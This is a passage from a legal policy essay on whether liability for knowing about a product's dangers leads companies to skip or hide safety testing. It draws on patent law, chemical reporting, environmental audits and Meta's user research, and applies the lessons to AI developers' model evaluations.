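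Employees can also put pressure on the company. People who took the job to find dangerous abilities may resign or complain publicly if managers cancel their tests. They may also become witnesses, so the company may still have to explain why it cancelled a test. A manager who expects this has less to gain from cancelling.

The rule against wilful blindness covers some of the remaining cases. Suppose the staff in the original example thought there was an 80% chance that the model was dangerous, and the developer avoided the perfect test so that it could deny knowing. If a court treated this as knowledge, releasing the untested model would cost the developer an average of $160 million, compared with $85 million for testing, so it would test.

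Society gains on balance from the test whenever the chance of danger is between 5% and 95%. Below that range it is better to release the model untested, and above it to add the safeguards without testing. But a developer that puts the chance at 10% or 30% does not think danger highly probable, so it can decline the test without being wilfully blind, even if its only reason is to avoid having the result on file. A prosecutor might still call the release reckless, but if the law punishes only knowledge, the developer faces no penalty for skipping the test.

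## What other industries show about penalties and testing

In theory, a penalty for knowing about a danger can lead a company to stop testing for it. Several industries have had such penalties for decades, which gives us some evidence of what companies do in practice. Some avoided looking for a danger, while others found one and kept it to themselves. These problems need different remedies, because a duty to publish results doesn't make a company run tests, and a duty to test doesn't make it disclose what it finds.

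### Engineers who may not read patents

The clearest example of deliberate ignorance comes from American patent law. A company that infringes a patent unknowingly still owes damages, but if the infringement was wilful, a judge can raise them to as much as three times the original amount, turning a $10 million award into $30 million. This is strict liability with an extra penalty for knowing, the same combination that led the developer in the earlier example to drop its test.

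An engineer who reads a patent may turn an innocent infringement into a wilful one. In *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, Lemley and Tangri (2003) criticised this rule for encouraging companies to stay ignorant, and described potential infringers as reasoning that "it is generally better not to know". Stanford Law School cites a later survey by one of its professors, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, in which 37% of researchers in electronics and software said they had been instructed not to read patents.

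The survey counted people rather than companies, and some of those people may have read patents anyway. Their managers may also have had a more ordinary reason for the instruction, since there are a great many patents and few engineers enjoy reading the legal language in them.

In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a patent infringer's culpability depends on what it knew when it acted. Under the earlier test, an infringer could usually escape increased damages if its lawyers presented a reasonable defence at trial, even if nobody had thought of that defence when the company copied the invention. The Court later reasoned the same way about the pharmacies in *Schutte*. Justice Stephen Breyer added in *Halo* that knowing about a patent should not by itself be enough for increased damages, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer that a company's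 engineers not read the patent.

Refusing to read patents is also risky. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), the patent owner alleged that the virtual-reality headset maker HTC told its employees not to read other people's patents. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness*, the judge thought this allegation was enough to let a wilful infringement claim go ahead. Another court that year found no wilful blindness and rejected a wilfulness claim before trial. The *Motiva* ruling is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*, because a general policy of not reading patents is weak evidence that anyone thought the company was very probably infringing a particular one.

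In *Enhancing Patent Damages*, Karshtedt (2018) proposes letting courts increase damages when a company recklessly fails to search for patents. Companies would then gain less by not looking. Similarly, a fine for not testing would remove the advantage an AI developer gets from not knowing about a model's dangers. Karshtedt would allow for differences between industries, and a rule on AI testing would need to allow for differences between fields, because a cybersecurity check that takes an afternoon may have no equivalent in biology.

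The patent evidence is most worrying for AI tests with little commercial value, such as those in biology, because a company would lose little by skipping them, just as it loses little by ignoring patents.

### Studies in the chemical companies' files

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires an American chemical company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. This standard partly relies on constructive knowledge, since a company cannot excuse itself by drawing an unreasonable conclusion from its own data. But section 8(e) does not require a company to collect data, so a company that runs no tests has less to report.

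In 1991 the EPA announced a partial amnesty to obtain reportable studies that companies still had in their files. According to its notice, companies had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing old studies (EPA, 1991). The agency did not accept that its guidance had been at fault, but it offered companies that audited their files a fixed penalty of up to $15,000 per study, capped at $1 million per company. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 per day of violation.

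At $15,000 per study, a company would reach the ceiling with its 67th study and pay nothing more for any others. The EPA also pressed companies to start early. In a revision that April, EPA (1991) promised to look favourably on requests for more time from companies with many records, but not from any company that had submitted nothing by 29 November.

The companies handed over thousands of studies and reports. This is strong evidence that they had tested without reporting the results, and some support for their complaint that the penalties had discouraged them from reporting. It does not show that the penalties had stopped them from testing. The total also overstates how many real dangers they had withheld, because a company that had reached the ceiling had an incentive to also send in doubtful studies.

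The EPA used a cap again after it accused Hewlett-Packard in 1998 of breaking several sections of the act. The company paid $112,750 for failing to give notice of a new chemical and agreed to audit its other facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* records that the audit found violations and that Hewlett-Packard paid the full $600,000. Because the company agreed to the audit in a settlement, the case is poor evidence that a cap alone will persuade a company to look for violations.

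The best-known case under section 8(e) also concerned a company that had tested. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. The EPA alleged that DuPont had evidence from 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, and did not report it for more than 20 years. It also alleged that DuPont later found the chemical in drinking water near its West Virginia plant and did not report that either. In 2005 DuPont settled without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Together these came to less than 0.1% of its sales that year.

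There is also evidence of tests that nobody ran, though it is harder to interpret. In 1998 the EPA examined nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It found a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7% of them, and none at all for 43%. But the EPA was counting published data, and the amnesty had recently shown how much unpublished data companies could have. Toxicity tests are also expensive, so many companies might have skipped them even if nobody could sue.

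*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) blamed the law of damages for part of the shortage of safety research. People who sue over a toxic product have to prove that it made them ill, and often only the manufacturer can pay for the long-term research that could prove it. A manufacturer that does the research may be paying for evidence against itself. Wagner proposed reversing the burden of proof for manufacturers that had skipped a minimum set of tests, so that they would have to prove that the product had not caused the illness.

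Wagner (2022) argued in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules should make corporations investigate what they have chosen not to know. The proposal builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court makes the defendant pay for research into the harm.

Ignorance would probably protect an AI developer less than it protects a chemical company, because experts can still test a saved model, but nobody can go back and study 20 years of exposure to a chemical.

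### Environmental audits

Many companies audit their own sites for breaches of environmental law. In 1995, the EPA began reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. More than 20 states went further, with laws that keep audit reports out of court, give companies immunity for violations they report, or both. Legislators passed these laws because companies said an honest audit was too dangerous to keep on file. AI developers' lawyers might say the same about an unclear test result.

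Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities reported their own violations to the EPA. Facilities were more likely to do so if the law gave them immunity for the violations they reported, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. The second result fits a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in which more than 90% of the companies that carried out audits said one reason was to find violations before a government inspector did.

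In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported their violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better with the law. Regulators inspected them less, and their improved compliance suggests that this was reasonable.

The evidence that secrecy encourages testing is weaker. A 1998 survey of manufacturing plants by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the states' audit laws had led to more auditing. Many of the laws were only a few years old, so companies may not yet have trusted them. Still, the finding should make legislators wary of a developer that promises to test more if its results stay out of court.

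Short and Toffel's work also leaves a gap that matters for AI, because they could count the violations that facilities reported but not the audits that facilities decided against. Immunity may have led companies to look harder, or only to admit more of what they already knew. Environmental audits also usually compare a site with a written rule, such as a limit on emissions or a deadline for paperwork, so an auditor can often say definitely whether the site complied. A developer's staff may finish a test without knowing whether the model is over the threshold.

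### Meta's research on its users

The social media cases are closer to AI. The companies study their own products, scientists disagree about the harm, and state attorneys general have sued under consumer protection laws like the one California is using against OpenAI.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the most direct accusation that a company stopped research because it disliked the results. School districts suing Meta cite a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who gave up Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work, and later told Congress that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

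Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. People who give up Facebook may feel better simply because they expect to. According to LegalReader, Stone called Mercury a pilot to test whether a staged design could overcome this problem, and said it had failed.

The flaw is real, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook. But one of Meta's researchers allegedly insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and a company that wanted the answer could have tried another design. That year, Meta did work with outside academics on a larger experiment with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram, some of whom were paid to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Allcott and colleagues (2025) found that these people's emotional state improved slightly. So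 even if the allegation about Mercury is true, Meta did not end all research of this kind.

Fear of a legal penalty may not have been the main motive either. The states sued in 2023, two years after newspapers published leaked Meta research. Meta allegedly dismissed Mercury's findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative", which suggests it was worried about its reputation.

Most of the other accusations are that Meta did the research and hid the findings. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted in public, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that Tennessee's attorney general, in a separate case, told the jury that Meta's employees had seen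 the harm in their research but that a public "warning never came".

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst defended keeping such research private, testifying that the leak had shown him how easily outsiders could misinterpret it. That is a reason to publish less rather than study less, though researchers who expect a leak may also avoid awkward questions.

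The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the technology companies, previewed a September 2025 Senate hearing in *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*. The witnesses, former Meta employees, alleged that the company had deleted, doctored and blocked safety research on dangers to children, including grooming and sexual harassment. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as youth safety in its virtual-reality division since 2022. That number is evidence that Meta did not stop all such research, but the company could have approved that many studies and still blocked the most damaging ones.

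### Disputed science and the states' settlement

Meta's executives had denied that its products were addictive, and the company argued that this could not have been a knowing lie because scientists have not established that social media addiction exists. AI developers are likely to copy this argument. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected it in her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) and sent the claim to trial. She reasoned that ordinary people could understand "addictive" to mean that teenagers used the products compulsively and to their own harm, whether or not the diagnostic manuals listed a disorder.

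Meta also argued that the beliefs of some employees did not count as the knowledge of the executives who spoke. The judge did not have to combine what different people knew, because there was evidence about the speakers themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had received emails in 2019 with research on "problematic use". He agreed under oath that Meta knew this was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

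By the same reasoning, if experts disagreed about a capability threshold, a jury could still consider whether a developer had lied about its model. But the judge decided only that a jury could find that Meta's executives knew. No jury decided that question in the states' case, because Meta settled in the second week of the trial.

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that Meta would pay 47 states over ten years. Meta put the total at $18 billion, apparently because it included a large award for Texas. About $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and matching the payment. The full $18 billion would cost Meta less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. The company denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026), and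 the agreement needed a court's approval.

Individual users have also sued. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and failed to warn people of the risks. It awarded $6 million, and both companies appealed. In October Meta settled with another teenager during a trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported. None of these outcomes established why Meta stopped Project Mercury.

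The states' settlement could make it harder for Meta to avoid or hide bad news. It creates an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being, and IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* notes that Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent. Those users may differ from the ones who don't. If the foundation is as independent as promised, Meta won't be able to cancel its studies or keep them private. The arrangement resembles Lahav's knowledge remedy.

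Other companies could draw the unwelcome lesson that studying their users can create evidence against them. Many of the documents that hurt Meta existed only because it employed researchers to study its users. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were less detailed. Those companies may have behaved better, or they may just have done less research.

### Not looking and hiding

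| Industry | Evidence that companies did not look | Evidence that they looked and hid the result |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 37% of researchers in electronics and software told not to read them | Little, since the patents are already public |
| Chemicals | No published basic toxicity data for 43% of major chemicals in 1998 | Thousands of studies produced by the amnesty; DuPont's alleged silence on PFOA |
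| Environmental audits | Unknown, because the studies count reports and not audits | Facilities report more after inspections and when they have immunity |
| Social media | Alleged end of Project Mercury, which Meta blames on a flawed method | Alleged gap between internal findings and public statements |

Outside patents, the evidence that companies hid results is stronger than the evidence that they avoided tests. That may be partly because hiding is easier to prove. A company that never ran a study has no results that could surface in an amnesty, a leak or a lawsuit, as hidden results can.

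If AI developers are mainly hiding test results, the best remedies are those that reveal existing documents, such as protection for whistleblowers and reduced penalties for companies that come forward. These measures will achieve little if developers are not testing. In that case, the law has to make an untested model more expensive for the developer than a tested one, which either Wagner's reversed burden of proof or a fine for not testing would do. Economic models suggest that heavier penalties for concealment could lead some companies to test less.

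### What AI developers have done

There is direct evidence that some AI developers have shortened their tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when it had once allowed several months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. A person who had tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster and that it was confident in its methods.

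Some developers also published less or published late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. A missing or late report does not mean the developer skipped the tests.

None of these decisions shows that a developer was afraid of what a test would prove in court. A company racing its rivals has an obvious reason to test quickly and put off paperwork. Protecting such a company from lawsuits would not slow it down, but a required minimum test would work whatever the motive.

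Lawyers' influence on the reports is harder to trace. VandeHei and Allen predicted that general counsels would press for less candour, but their prediction is not evidence that anyone removed a finding. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary of its work on Mythos 5.2, but that is not evidence of a removal either, unless the earlier draft shows what changed.

OpenAI's conduct over Astra is evidence against the theory that legal danger quickly discourages testing. On that theory, the company had good reason to stop in August, when Florida had already sued it and its results on Astra were still unclear. It kept testing until it had a definite and more damaging answer. But OpenAI also badly needed to look careful after the Hugging Face attack, so a developer under less scrutiny might have chosen differently.

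California's complaint about gaps in OpenAI's public record of incidents, by contrast, is an accusation of hiding.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could start by comparing two groups of tests within the same company. Suppose a developer normally spends 400 hours testing a new model's programming skills and 200 hours testing whether it could help with a biological weapon. After a major lawsuit over what the company knew, it spends 390 hours on programming and 90 on biology. A tight schedule would have sharply reduced both, so the difference would suggest that the lawsuit discouraged the biology tests. If the biology hours had stayed at 200 but the written analysis of the results had shrunk from 30 pages to three, the company would be cutting back on written records rather than on testing.

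Researchers would need records of the hours spent, attempts made and tests cancelled for every major release over several years, before and after each important lawsuit or new law. They would also need saved copies of the models, so that independent testers could run a full set of tests on each one and find out what the developer had missed. The records alone wouldn't show this, because a company can spend 200 hours on a test that was never likely to find anything.

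Even then, lawsuits often follow accidents, and an accident changes a company's behaviour in other ways. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Congress could have regulators choose half of all major releases at random and guarantee, before testing began, that nobody could use an unclear result from those releases to prove what the developer knew. If penalties for knowing about dangers discourage testing, developers would probably test the protected models more thoroughly than the others.

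With 32 major releases a year, 16 in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were large, about one standard deviation. After three years, it could detect an effect a little over half that size. Developers would know they were being watched and might test every model more thoroughly during the trial. Victims of a protected model would also lose evidence that victims of other models could use, so the guarantee should not cover clear results or emails from staff who thought the model was dangerous.
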